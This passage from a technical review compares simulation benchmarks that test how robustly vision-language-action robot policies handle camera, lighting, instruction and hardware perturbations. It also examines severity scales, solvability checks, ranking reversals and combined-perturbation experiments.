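At level 3, each of the three turns is therefore about 5.8 degrees. Each turn can be positive or negative, which gives eight possible views. All eight use turns of the same size, so a level doesn't mix large and tiny changes.

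Four of the axes leave the images unchanged. If the software rotates every command by 10 degrees, the first image of the episode is identical to the normal one, but a command to move straight ahead sends the hand off to one side. This is not a covariate shift, because the same observation now requires a different action. The policy receives no information about which fault is active and can detect it only from how the arm moves.

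Unlike COLOSSEUM, LIBERO-RIG doesn't restrict training data. One of the nine policies in the study had been trained on the altered camera views in LIBERO-Plus. Comparing it with policies that hadn't helps show whether such training works, but readers need to know what each policy was trained on to interpret its score. Pooled success across the eight policies tested on all four suites falls from 93.2% in nominal conditions to 50.9% at level 5.

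### Manifests and checks on the software

COLOSSEUM's configuration file stores a range and a seed, from which the software generates the perturbation values. The same seed reproduces the same values as long as the software makes its random draws in the same order. If a later version makes one extra draw at the start, every episode may get a different value, even though the seed hasn't changed.

A manifest stores the values themselves. In LIBERO-RIG, the level fixes the size of the change, so the manifest mainly supplies the direction. An entry might specify that episode 17 of a certain task has the camera tilted up, turned left and rolled clockwise. There are 107,000 entries, one for each of the 500 episodes in each of the 210 perturbed and four nominal conditions. Each file has a checksum, a short code computed from its contents, so that anyone can detect a later edit. Two groups that test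 different policies a year apart can therefore pair their results episode by episode.

Other checks make sure that the software applies what the manifest contains. Before any run, the harness must exactly reproduce stored reference results, which would expose a changed library. The code for table height checks the scene at every reset and stops with an error if the change would have no effect. Without that check, an episode could run under nominal conditions but be recorded as perturbed, a mislabeling like the one Li and colleagues found in their own harness.

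A manifest can't make episodes repeat exactly. The policy NORA doesn't use the wrist camera, so moving that camera should not affect its results. They were the same at all five perturbation levels, but differed from its nominal results in 30 of 2,000 episodes, with a net gain of four successes. Cui and colleagues have not found the cause, which could be a difference in the code for perturbed runs or in numerical rounding. They don't interpret any difference that small.

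The full test also takes a lot of computing time. Testing OpenVLA-OFT took about 36 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors. MolmoAct, which writes out its reasoning before it acts, took about 5,900 machine-hours for the same 107,000 episodes. Groups with less computing power may run only part of the benchmark. For a first screening, Cui and colleagues ran ten episodes per task instead of 50. In one condition with a slow control rate, π0.5 scored 38% in the screening and 32% in the full test. Chance can easily explain that gap, but a paper would need to state which version it used.

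### Checking that the task is still possible

If a perturbation makes a task impossible, a score of zero provides no information about the policy. Cui and colleagues use different checks for different kinds of fault.

Moving a camera doesn't affect the physics, so the robot can still do the task, but objects needed for the goal may be out of view. The team replayed one human demonstration of each task under every camera change and counted the pixels that each important object covered. An object counts as visible in a frame if it covers at least 15 pixels, and a camera view counts as blind if any object needed for the goal is visible in fewer than 5% of the frames. By this rule, 2,017 of the 40,000 camera episodes are blind, nearly always because the object is hidden or outside the picture from the start. The robot may still be able to complete some of these episodes, because the policy also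 has a wrist camera.

For rotated commands, the team replayed human demonstrations with each command rotated back by the same angle. These replays succeeded 93% to 107% as often as replays on the unaltered robot. Figures above 100% are due to chance, since each comes from only 20 replays. A controller that corrected for the rotation could therefore still do the tasks, even at level 5.

The check for control rate, base position and table height had more problems. It used a scripted controller that followed the path of a demonstration and corrected itself from the arm's true position. The controller fell short in 30 of 80 cases, and the team first planned to drop those cases from the benchmark. The policies' results then showed that the controller was at fault. In 29 of the 30 cases, at least one policy reached 30% or more of its nominal success rate, and in the remaining case, four policies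 had 20 successes in total. On one group of mild table-height tests, the controller succeeded 63% of the time, while every policy succeeded at least 94% of the time.

Dropping the 30 cases would have raised the average scores of four policies by 0.7 to 1.6 points, helped the less robust ones most, and reversed the order of π0 and π0.5 on table height. Cui and colleagues now publish the results of the checks but count every episode. COLOSSEUM may have a similar bias, because it creates episodes by having a motion planner demonstrate the task and moves on to another episode if the planner fails. This excludes impossible scenes, but also possible ones that the planner can't handle.

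LIBERO-RIG's guarantee also has a gap. It covers whole conditions, each containing ten tasks, so a condition could pass the check even if one of its tasks were nearly impossible. With oversized gripper pads at level 5, no policy put a certain mug in the microwave in more than two of 22 episodes. The gripper could pick up the mug but dropped it on the way. Cui and colleagues attribute this to an unstable grip, and the few successes support their explanation, but the task is at least much harder than before.

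A suite may leave out a perturbation even if it is solvable. In a pilot test, carrying out each command 400 milliseconds late reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 1%, the largest drop the team measured. Scripted replays could compensate for the delay in every condition. The team still left delay out of the score, because software that waits for the arm to settle before requesting a new action removes the problem without changing the policy. Leaving it out is reasonable for comparing policies, but a robot's owner would want to know how much delay can affect performance.

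### What counts as a camera change

Suites that agree on the name of a factor can define it differently, as the table shows for cameras.

| Suite | What changes | Size | Choice of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor World | Position | Continuous ranges of several widths | 100 random draws |
| COLOSSEUM | Position and angle of three fixed cameras | Up to 0.1 in position and 0.05 in angle on each axis | Random draws, no levels |
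| LIBERO-RIG, camera turned | Angle of the scene camera | 2°, 5°, 10°, 15° or 25° | Direction from the manifest |
| LIBERO-RIG, camera moved | Position of the scene camera, which the software re-aims at the workspace | 5°, 10°, 20°, 35° or 50° around the workspace, with a change in distance | Direction from the manifest |

LIBERO-Plus, meanwhile, varies the viewpoint and the field of view of the scene camera, and LIBERO-RIG makes the field of view a separate axis.

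COLOSSEUM's configuration gives no units. If they are metres and radians, which its simulator normally uses, the camera turns by at most about 5 degrees, the same as level 2 in LIBERO-RIG, and shifts by at most about 17 cm. For a camera one metre from the workspace, that shift is a move of roughly 10 degrees around the workspace, which is also level 2. A policy could therefore be robust to camera changes on COLOSSEUM without having been tested on anything like LIBERO-RIG's upper three levels.

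The suites also differ in whether they give the policy information about the change. PerAct combines images and depth readings into a three-dimensional grid, which requires the cameras' positions. In COLOSSEUM's physical trials, Pumacay and colleagues recalibrated the camera after moving it, so the policy received the camera's correct new position. LIBERO-RIG gives the policy no such information, as when someone bumps a camera and nobody recalibrates it.

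### Severity levels have no common scale

Level 3 in LIBERO-RIG means a camera turned by 10 degrees, a table 4 cm too high or too low, or a control rate of 50 Hz. Cui and colleagues note that the levels are ordered within each axis but have no common scale across axes, so these changes may not be equally severe. They also don't claim that the levels match how much real equipment drifts. The control-rate levels aren't ordered by severity even within their own axis, since the fourth level, 5 Hz, is far more harmful than the fifth, 100 Hz.

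The size of the perturbation at each level can affect which kind looks most harmful. At level 3, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 56% of episodes with the scene camera moved and in 56% with the robot's base moved, so it seems equally sensitive to both. But level 3 for the camera is 20 degrees. If the designers had chosen 10 degrees, which is now level 2, the success rate with the camera moved would be 85%, and moving the base would look much more harmful than moving the camera.

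Some axes combine two quantities, and how to pair their values is another arbitrary choice. Level 3 for the robot's base is a 5 cm shift together with a 10 degree rotation. If performance drops, readers can't tell from the result which of the two caused it, or what would happen with 10 cm and 5 degrees.

Designers could instead set the levels by frequency, so that level 3 is, say, a fault found in one installation in a hundred, but that would require measurements from many working robots. They could also adjust the steps until a reference policy's performance fell by the same amount on every axis. The levels would then reflect that policy's weaknesses, and level 3 might be trivial for a newer policy on one axis and impossible on another.

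Cui and colleagues also report results in physical units, which avoids the problem as long as each axis stays separate. They list the largest change each policy withstands before its success rate drops below 80%. OpenVLA-OFT withstands a camera rotation of 5 degrees, a 30% error in movement strength, or a 2 cm base shift combined with a 5-degree base rotation. π0.5 withstands a camera rotation of 15 degrees, an error in movement strength of at least 50%, or a 5 cm base shift combined with a 10-degree base rotation. An engineer can measure how far a camera has turned and compare that with the policy's limit.

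Computing a single robustness score still requires deciding how much each fault counts. LIBERO-RIG's overall ranking weights all 11 axes equally, and four of them involve cameras, so camera results make up more than a third of the total.

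## Experiments that change one factor at a time

The most harmful changes differed between experiments on the early suites. In Factor World, Xie and colleagues found that new camera positions were the hardest for policies to handle and new backgrounds the easiest. In COLOSSEUM, Pumacay and colleagues tested five policies, whose success rates fell by 30% to 50% across the factors. The most harmful changes were extra objects on the table, a new colour for the object the robot handles, and different lighting. Neither study tested today's VLAs, but newer suites do, mostly on LIBERO's tasks.

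### Moved objects and changed tasks in LIBERO-PRO

Standard LIBERO tests policies on the tasks they trained on, with the objects in almost the same places, so a policy could score well by repeating memorised movements. To check for this, *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA, π0.5 and its predecessor π0, with 50 episodes per task. It changed the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the background, or the task itself.

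Moving the objects greatly reduced success rates. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of episodes, while OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded. In a separate test of distance, OpenVLA and π0 always failed when an object was moved more than 0.2 units, and π0.5 always failed beyond about 0.4. If the units are metres, as is usual in the simulator, the smaller limit is 20 cm, a long way on a tabletop.

The robots often reached for where the object used to be. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still closed its gripper at the usual spot. When they put a can of soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup. An instruction of random letters produced nearly the same movements as the real one. These are single illustrations without success counts, but they are consistent with the robot having memorised its movements.

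Results on changed tasks are harder to interpret. These tasks give the robot a new goal, so the right actions differ from those it learned. A policy that fails at them has not learned to do new tasks, which is a different weakness from failing at a learned task when the lights dim.

Papers that use LIBERO-PRO don't all run it the same way. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) uses 20 episodes per task and reports four of the five kinds of change, omitting background changes. When the success rate is near 50%, the margin of error for one suite and one kind of change is about ±7 points with 20 episodes per task, compared with ±4 with 50.

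### Seven factors and ten policies in LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies on seven factors. The table shows how many percentage points performance fell under each factor, both on average across the ten policies and for three of them individually. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs its movements in a compressed code.

| Factor | Ten policies | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0-FAST |
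|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 62.1 | 37.4 | 78.5 | 19.1 |
| Robot's starting pose | 60.1 | 59.9 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| Image noise | 39.8 | 20.4 | 43.9 | 9.7 |
| Object layout | 29.7 | 20.0 | 23.0 | 15.2 |
| Lighting | 29.6 | 11.3 | 27.1 | 12.5 |
| Instruction wording | 25.3 | 15.6 | 22.1 | 22.2 |
| Background | 23.1 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 17.8 |

The abstract of *LIBERO-Plus*, in the version published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, describes performance falling from 95% to below 30% under "modest perturbations". Some of the camera changes are not modest, moving the camera 15 to 75 degrees around the scene or up to twice as far away, though others only turn it by 2 to 10 degrees. The ten-policy average is also weighted towards one design, since four of the ten policies are versions of OpenVLA-OFT.

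The two versions of OpenVLA-OFT in the table provide a nearly controlled comparison of policies, because they differ mainly in the wrist camera. LIBERO-Plus changes only the scene camera, so a policy with a wrist camera keeps one familiar view. To test how much that view helps, Fei and colleagues replaced the scene camera's images with black frames. Three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes. With both cameras blacked out, success fell to nearly zero.

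Two further tests suggest that rewording the instructions caused only a modest loss because the policies largely ignore them. With no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on LIBERO-Object and much worse only on LIBERO-Long. When the instruction and the goal changed from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, policies mostly carried out the original task, and success fell almost to zero.

Fei and colleagues began with 14,000 altered tasks, removed those that all or most policies solved, and balanced the rest across finer types of change. The final benchmark has 10,030 tasks. Most policies' lighting scores went up, even though removing easy tasks should lower them. NORA's rose from 31.0% to 45.7%. The balancing presumably changed which kinds of lighting the test contains. If so, a change in that mix alone can shift a policy's lighting score by about 15 points.

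The benchmark's five difficulty levels also differ from the severity levels in other suites. Fei and colleagues set them by how many of four reference policies solved each task, from all four at level 1 to none at level 5. By definition, those four policies average 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% success across the levels, so their downward curves don't show that success falls as a camera moves farther.

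Later policies have different weak points. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the policy ABot-M0 scores 80.0% over the whole benchmark. Its lowest scores are for changes to the robot's starting pose (60.8%) and the camera (65.7%). *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a policy that scores 87.8% overall and 96.2% on starting poses, but only 60.9% with a changed camera. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) drops by 78.8 points to 9.8% when the camera changes, and the paper describes the camera as the only factor on which the policy fails.

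### Two policies with opposite weaknesses in COLOSSEUM V2

In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared π0.5 with ACT, a much smaller policy without pretraining, on 28 tasks for one or two robot arms. They trained both policies on 100 unperturbed demonstrations per task, then ran 200 episodes for every combination of task and perturbation. The 19 perturbations include visual changes, altered instructions, different object sizes and random starting positions.

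Visual changes lowered ACT's performance by about 29% on both sets of tasks and π0.5's by 8% to 10%. Rewording the instruction lowered ACT's performance by less than 1% but π0.5's by 19% to 24%, and random words lowered π0.5's even more. Morgan and colleagues suspect that ACT does not use the instruction, as seems to be the case for OpenVLA-OFT on some LIBERO tasks. Random starting positions hurt both policies, especially with two arms, where performance fell by 40.9% for ACT and 51.4% for π0.5. Changing the size of the handled object did no harm on average and sometimes helped, as with a bigger banana, which is easier to scoop up.

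The paper doesn't always make clear whether these losses are percentage points or shares of the nominal rate. For rewording on two-armed tasks, it gives π0.5's loss as 24.0% in one place and 63.6% in another. A fall from about 38% to 14% would fit both figures if the first is in points and the second is relative. But π0.5's nominal average on the two-armed tasks is only 12.6%, so the 38% could only be an average over tasks it did well on. The average losses do leave out tasks with a nominal rate under 10%, so they may cover different tasks for each policy.

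The unit matters because the nominal rates are low and unequal. ACT averages 29.2% with one arm and 44.5% with two, while π0.5 averages 21.2% and 12.6%. If the visual losses are in points, π0.5 may look more robust partly because its lower rates had less room to fall. All four rates are far below the 97% that π0.5 reaches on LIBERO. Morgan and colleagues trained the two policies with very different settings, including 256 examples per training step for ACT and four for π0.5, so training may explain part of the contrast.

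### Eleven hardware faults in LIBERO-RIG

Cui and colleagues ran nine policies for a total of 881,500 episodes. Pooled success across eight of them was 93.2% in nominal conditions, less than two points lower at level 1, 76.7% at level 3, and 50.9% at level 5. The level 3 figure comes from 168,000 episodes, which would give a margin of ±0.2 points if they were independent. Allowing for the similarity between episodes of the same task widens the interval about twelvefold, to 74.2–78.9%.

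At level 3, the faults ranked as follows:

| Fault | Success at level 3 |
|---|---|
| Scene camera moved | 44.8% |
| Scene camera turned | 59.6% |
| Robot base moved and rotated | 69.2% |
| Movement commands rotated | 75.2% |
| Scene camera's field of view changed | 77.7% |
| Different control rate | 78.6% |
| Table raised or lowered | 84.6% |
| Gripper pads worn or oversized | 84.6% |
| Wrist camera turned and shifted | 89.0% |
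| Movements too strong or too weak | 90.8% |
| Noise in the reported hand position | 93.1% |

This order depends on the level. At level 4, success is lowest when the control rate drops to 5 Hz (15.3%). At level 5, it is lowest when commands are rotated (27.9%), followed closely by moving the camera (30.6%) and turning it (30.7%).

Even at level 3, a large gap between two faults may not be statistically significant. The effects of turning the camera and changing the control rate differ by 19 points, but the difference was not significant after Cui and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, because which fault is worse varies by policy. A rate of 50 Hz severely affects Cosmos Policy, which predicts video along with its actions, but does much less harm to most of the others. The effects of noise in the reported hand position and errors in movement strength differ by only 2.3 points,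 but that difference is significant because it is consistent.

### Why noise in the reported hand position does no harm

The last row of the table is surprising because a robot that is wrong about where its hand is would be expected to miss objects. In LIBERO-RIG, the noise affects only the numbers that the policy receives. The controller, the software that carries out the policy's commands, still uses the true joint positions, so the arm moves exactly as commanded. The policy can also see the arm in the camera images.

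Cui and colleagues checked this explanation with OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Spatial. They first replaced the reported hand position with corrupted values, and success stayed at its nominal 97.0%. They then put the noise into the controller's own estimate of the arm's position, which made the arm move wrongly.

| Noise in position | Only the policy's input | The controller's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
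| 2 mm | 98.2% | 99% |
| 5 mm | 97.0% | 98% |
| 10 mm | 97.2% | 89% |
| 20 mm | 96.0% | 47% |

The second column has only 100 episodes per row, but a fall to 47% is far larger than chance would explain. A faulty joint sensor on a physical robot would usually send wrong readings to both the policy and the controller, so LIBERO-RIG's score understates the harm from such a fault.

The average also combines three kinds of policy. NORA and MolmoAct never use the reported position, so noise doesn't change their results at all. Most of the others receive it but hardly respond to it. Cui and colleagues measured this at the first step of an episode, when the images are still identical and cannot cause a difference in the action. For π0.5, the action changed no more than it does between two ordinary runs. X-VLA relies on the reported position because its actions tell the arm where to go instead of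 how far to move. Its first action changed a lot, and its success rate fell from 97.6% to 77.7% at level 5.

### Policies that change order in LIBERO-MOR

In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven policies on 22 perturbations, each at three severity levels. The perturbations affect the images, the instruction, the robot's reading of its own position, its actions or the objects in the scene. Each policy attempted every task from five starting states per condition, for a total of 200 nominal and 13,200 perturbed episodes per policy.

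| Policy | Nominal success | Success under perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 62.7% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 59.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% |

GR00T and AVA-VLA tie in the nominal test, but GR00T leads by 7.7 points under perturbation. CogACT is just behind both in the nominal test, but under perturbation it is just ahead of GR00T and well ahead of AVA-VLA. Its nominal deficit is two successes in 200 episodes, which chance easily explains. The perturbed test therefore shows a difference that the nominal test was too easy and too small to detect, rather than reversing a well-established ranking.

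Other suites show stronger reversals in ranking. In LIBERO-Plus, π0 scores 94.2% and π0-FAST 85.5% under nominal conditions, but on the final benchmark π0 scores 53.6% and π0-FAST 61.6%. X-VLA has the highest nominal score in LIBERO-RIG but ranks sixth of eight under perturbation.

A single perturbation can account for much of a lead. One of LIBERO-MOR's tests adds one to three irrelevant clauses to the instruction. GR00T succeeds in 63.0% of these episodes on average and AVA-VLA in 1.3%. The overall score weights all 22 perturbations equally, so this test alone supplies

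$$\frac{63.0-1.3}{22}\approx 2.8$$

of the 7.7 points between them. OpenVLA-OFT also fails nearly every time with the added clauses, although it copes with rewording and typing errors. A user who gives the robot short, fixed instructions could ignore this weakness.

The size of the losses is open to doubt because every perturbation, even at its mildest level, lowers π0.5's success rate by at least 21 percentage points. This includes saving the images as high-quality JPEG files, which should barely change them. Adding one object to the scene lowers the success rate to 75.5%, but adding five leaves it at 93.0%. Chen and colleagues suggest reasons why a stronger perturbation might sometimes do less harm, such as chance or lucky effects along the robot's path, but these would not explain why every mild change lowers success so much.

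The nominal and perturbed runs may also differ in something other than the perturbation, such as the time limit. The paper gives a limit of 220 steps for every suite, but the usual limit for LIBERO-Long is 520. If all the Long tasks ran out of time, no policy could exceed 75%, which is close to π0.5's score under most mild perturbations. But π0.5 scored 97.0% in the nominal run and 93.0% with five extra objects, so the time limit could explain the lower scores only if it varied between runs. Running the perturbation code with every change set to zero would show whether the code itself lowers the scores. Until someone does this, comparisons between two perturbed conditions are safer than comparisons with the nominal score.

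### What training on a suite's perturbations buys

One remedy for policies that fail when the camera moves is to train them on data from varied camera positions. Fei and colleagues replayed LIBERO's demonstrations in altered scenes, kept more than 20,000 successful replays and trained OpenVLA-OFT further on them. On LIBERO-Plus, its success rate with a changed camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, and its overall score from 67.9% to 79.5%.

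The training cameras differed from the test cameras by only 5 degrees, so the gain could come from learning views very close to those in the test. The training data contained no altered starting poses for the robot, and the new policy scored 30.3% on them. The version of OpenVLA-OFT that Fei and colleagues used for comparison scored 21.7%, while another version, trained separately for each suite, scored 31.9%.

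LIBERO-RIG provides an independent test because it defined its own camera changes. It ran the further-trained checkpoint and ordinary OpenVLA-OFT on all 11 faults. The table shows success averaged over the five levels.

| Fault | OpenVLA-OFT | After LIBERO-Plus training |
|---|---|---|
| Scene camera turned | 70.1% | 86.7% |
| Scene camera moved | 59.0% | 78.7% |
| Scene camera's field of view changed | 87.4% | 92.2% |
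| Wrist camera turned and shifted | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Movement commands rotated | 67.3% | 66.3% |
| Robot base moved and rotated | 58.9% | 60.8% |

On the five faults not in the table, the two policies also differ by less than two points. The benefit therefore carries over to another suite's changes to the scene camera, which memorising a set of test views would not achieve, but it doesn't extend to the other camera on the same robot. The overall average rises from 76.1% to 79.6%, and the three scene-camera faults account for the whole increase. If the suite had tested only camera changes, the training would have seemed to improve robustness in general.

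Such training can also reduce nominal success. Before finishing LIBERO-RIG, Cui and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on demonstrations replayed with random camera positions. The camera scores improved on the two suites that supplied most of the replays, but nominal success on LIBERO-Long fell to 69%. A second mixture with more long tasks brought it back to 85% but lost most of the camera gains. Neither version beat the original policy overall. This was a small pilot with ten episodes per task, and a better mixture might avoid the trade-off.

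### How far the rankings agree

| Suite | Most harmful | Least harmful |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO | Moved objects, changed tasks | New object appearance, rewording |
| LIBERO-Plus | Camera viewpoint, robot's starting pose | Background, rewording |
| COLOSSEUM V2, ACT | Visual changes, random object positions | Altered instructions |
| COLOSSEUM V2, π0.5 | Altered instructions, random object positions | Object size |
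| LIBERO-RIG, level 3 | Scene camera moved or turned | Noise in the reported hand position |
| LIBERO-MOR | Part of the image covered, noise in the reported hand position | Added objects |

The suites' results differ partly because they test different factors. Only LIBERO-MOR tests policies with part of the image covered, and LIBERO-RIG leaves out lighting, backgrounds and instructions. Moving the scene camera is among the most harmful changes whenever recent VLAs are tested with large camera changes on LIBERO, while background changes usually have a mild effect on policies with a wrist camera.

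Other conflicts disappear when the categories match. LIBERO-Plus combines added and moved objects in one layout factor, which looks fairly harmless, while moving objects looks disastrous in LIBERO-PRO. When Fei and colleagues separated the two changes, the performance of several policies fell little with added objects and a lot with moved ones, in line with LIBERO-PRO. Added objects also do the least harm in LIBERO-MOR. They were among the most harmful changes in the original COLOSSEUM, but it tested older policies on different tasks, so both results may be right.

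The effect of rewording on π0.5 may also depend on the tasks. In LIBERO-MOR, even the strongest rewording leaves it within about eight points of its best score under any mild perturbation, but in COLOSSEUM V2, rewording lowers its performance by 19% or more. The test with blank instructions showed that many LIBERO scenes reveal the task without any instruction. But the two groups used different π0.5 checkpoints, and no experiment has separated the effect of the tasks from that of the training.

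The results for noise in the reported hand position are harder to reconcile. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 52%, 24% and 11.5% of episodes at LIBERO-MOR's three levels, while a checkpoint with the same name keeps 94.7% at LIBERO-RIG's harshest. The amount of noise doesn't explain the gap, because LIBERO-MOR's mildest level has less noise (1 cm and 5 degrees) than LIBERO-RIG's harshest (5 cm and 8 degrees).

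LIBERO-MOR's noise may also reach the controller, which would make the arm move wrongly. That would be a coding error, since Chen and colleagues describe the noise as a change to the policy's input. It also wouldn't explain why OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in only 6.5% of episodes when LIBERO-MOR replaces the position reading with zeros at every step. In the control experiment by Cui and colleagues, however, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded just as often when the reported position was useless. Zeros may disrupt the network more than other wrong values do, or LIBERO-MOR may also blank out the gripper reading, which LIBERO-RIG leaves intact. Running both suites' noise through the same test harness would settle the matter.

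Results for π0 under camera changes also conflict. It succeeds in 15.8% of LIBERO-Plus's camera episodes, some of which turn the camera by only 2 to 10 degrees. In LIBERO-RIG, a checkpoint with the same name succeeds in 78% of episodes after a 10-degree turn, and in 36% when the camera moves 50 degrees around the workspace. LIBERO-Plus includes larger moves, but they would have to make up nearly the whole test to produce such a low average. OpenVLA-OFT's camera scores are similar in the two suites, so the conflict may come from how one of the groups ran π0. Auditors have since found bugs in both LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO that may also affect some of these figures.

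### What a one-factor test can attribute

If only the camera moves and the task, starting state, checkpoint and software stay the same, a drop in success beyond chance must come from the camera. Identifying the cause this way is the design's main strength, but it applies only to the average effect on one policy, for the tasks and range of changes tested. *RoboSeed* cautions that LIBERO-Plus's categories differ in difficulty and composition, so comparing their scores doesn't show which factor causes more trouble in general.

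Changing a single setting can also change several things at once. Lowering the control rate from 20 Hz to 5 Hz makes each action last 200 milliseconds instead of 50. At 20 Hz, the arm covers only about 17% of the commanded distance before the next command arrives, and policies learn to command larger movements than they need. At 5 Hz, the arm covers about 64%, so it overshoots. OpenVLA-OFT also uses new images only every 1.6 seconds instead of every 0.4, because it still carries out eight actions between them.

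Cui and colleagues changed one part of the problem at a time to find out what matters most. Each percentage is the share of its nominal success that a policy kept at 5 Hz.

| Condition at 5 Hz | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 9.9% | 50.0% |
| Four times as much time | 20.6% | 80.4% |
| New images as often as at 20 Hz | 80.3% | 89.0% |

For OpenVLA-OFT, the long wait between images causes most of the loss in performance. For π0.5, which normally carries out only five actions before using a new image, extra time helps almost as much as shortening that wait. The one-factor result was correct for both controllers, but describing them as "sensitive to the control rate" would have suggested the wrong repair for at least one of them.

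Explaining why one policy is more robust than another requires a different experiment, which changes the policy and keeps the perturbation fixed. X-VLA loses less than a point when the software rotates its commands, while OpenVLA-OFT loses about 29. Cui and colleagues suggest that X-VLA can correct its course because it aims for a fixed position at every step, whereas errors in relative movements add up. This is plausible, but X-VLA also differs from the others in its training data and in how many actions it plans ahead. Comparing OpenVLA-OFT with and without a wrist camera gives better evidence about design, because so much else stays the same. However, each version was trained only once, and neither result can be used to predict what happens when the camera moves and the lights dim together.

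## Experiments that combine perturbations

Dim light and a moved camera can easily occur together, but a policy's success rates under each change alone don't determine its success rate under both. Suppose a policy succeeds from 75 of 100 starting states in dim light and from 75 of the same 100 with a moved camera. If the same 25 states cause the failures in both tests, the policy succeeds under both changes from 75 states. If the two sets of failures don't overlap, it succeeds from only 50. If the failures are independent, the expected number is 100 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56.

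For any two success rates a and b, the share of states that survive both tests lies between a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and b. This range usually widens as perturbations are added. If six perturbations each leave a 95% success rate, the share of states that survive all six could be anywhere from 70% to 95%, and would be 73.5% if the failures were independent.

These figures count states that pass separate tests, so they predict success under the combined change only if the perturbations don't interact. A policy may find the edge of a cup in dim light or from a new camera angle but miss it when both change, and success could then fall below 50%. Changes can also offset each other. If a moved camera makes the policy reach 2 cm too far left and a faulty motor pushes the arm 2 cm to the right, success could rise above 75%.

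### Two experiments on pairs

In Factor World, Xie and colleagues tested all 21 pairs of seven factors. For 16 pairs, the success rate was within 6% of the rate for the harder factor alone, as happens when both factors cause failures in almost all the same trials. Two pairs, each involving added objects, were easier than the harder factor alone. Results were similar on a physical robot, which succeeded in 52.8% of trials with a new table texture, 55.6% with a new texture and background, and 50.0% with a new texture and added objects. Those rates match 19, 20 and 18 successes in 36 trials, which is too few trials to rule out a moderate effect from adding the second factor. Xie and colleagues concluded that researchers can study factors one at a time.

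Fei and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with OpenVLA-OFT. They tested 15 pairs of LIBERO-Plus perturbations, with 2,000 trials per pair. For every pair, the success rate was lower than the product of the success rates under each perturbation alone. The table shows four of the pairs.

| Pair | Success alone | If failures are independent | Minimum without interaction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
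| Background, camera | 85.8%, 57.3% | 49.1% | 43.1% | 37.7% |
| Background, image noise | 85.8%, 71.5% | 61.3% | 57.3% | 51.1% |
| Lighting, camera | 82.1%, 57.3% | 47.0% | 39.4% | 39.7% |
| Camera, robot's starting pose | 57.3%, 39.1% | 22.4% | 0% | 19.1% |

A score below the product doesn't prove that the perturbations interact, because they could also be causing failures from different starting states. The first two pairs are stronger evidence because they fall 5 and 6 points below the lowest rate possible without interaction, and chance would explain only about 3.5 points. This holds only if the paired trials used the same mix of scenes and perturbation sizes as the single ones.

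Differences in training data may explain why the two studies disagree. The physical robot's training data varied most in the factors that Xie and colleagues paired, whereas OpenVLA-OFT learned from standard LIBERO scenes. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

### The paired design of LIBERO-CTRL

Neither study followed the same starting state from the separate tests to the combined one. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, built a benchmark called LIBERO-CTRL to do this. It has six axes: camera, lighting, the robot's starting pose, image quality, errors in carrying out movements, and instruction wording. The experiment went as follows:

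1. From each of LIBERO's 40 tasks, they randomly chose ten of the 50 stored starting states and used the same 400 states for every policy.
2. For each axis and each of three severity levels, they fixed ten presets in advance. The ten camera presets at one level, for example, are equally large changes in different directions.
3. They matched presets to starting states, so a task's first state always gets the first preset on every axis.
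4. Each policy attempted all 400 states under each axis alone.
5. It then attempted the same states with all six matched presets at once.

Seven conditions at three levels make 8,400 perturbed episodes per policy. To set the size of a change with several parts, Sawada and Kasahara divide each part by a fixed scale and take the square root of the sum of squares. This size is 2 at the mild level, 4 at the medium and 8 at the strong. For a camera preset that only moved sideways around the scene, these sizes would be about 7, 14 and 28 degrees. Wording has no such scale, so its levels range from new vocabulary to completely restructured sentences.

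The design identifies two outcomes that overall success rates don't show. In an emergent failure, the policy succeeds under each of the six changes alone but fails under all six together. In a compensated success, it fails under at least one change alone but succeeds under all six together. The table gives both as shares of the 400 states. The last column is the combined success rate minus the share of states in which the policy passed all six separate tests.

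| Policy and severity | Emergent failures | Compensated successes | States that changed outcome | Net difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-JEPA, mild | 9.75% | 8.75% | 18.5% | −1.0 |
| UniVLA, mild | 16.5% | 12.5% | 29.0% | −4.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, medium | 13.5% | 13.75% | 27.25% | +0.25 |
| π0.5, medium | 20.25% | 13.25% | 33.5% | −7.0 |
| VLA-JEPA, medium | 22.75% | 11.75% | 34.5% | −11.0 |

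The 34.5% total for VLA-JEPA, a policy that also learns to predict future states, is the highest for any of the six policies at any level. This total is the sum of the two outcomes, so it isn't a failure rate.

At mild severity, VLA-JEPA's similar totals on the separate and combined tests hide a large change in which starting states led to failure. The policy passed all six separate tests from 352 states (88%) and passed the combined test from 348 (87%). But 39 of its 52 failures in the combined test (75%) came from states where it had passed every separate test. It also passed the combined test from 35 of the 48 states where it had failed at least one separate test.

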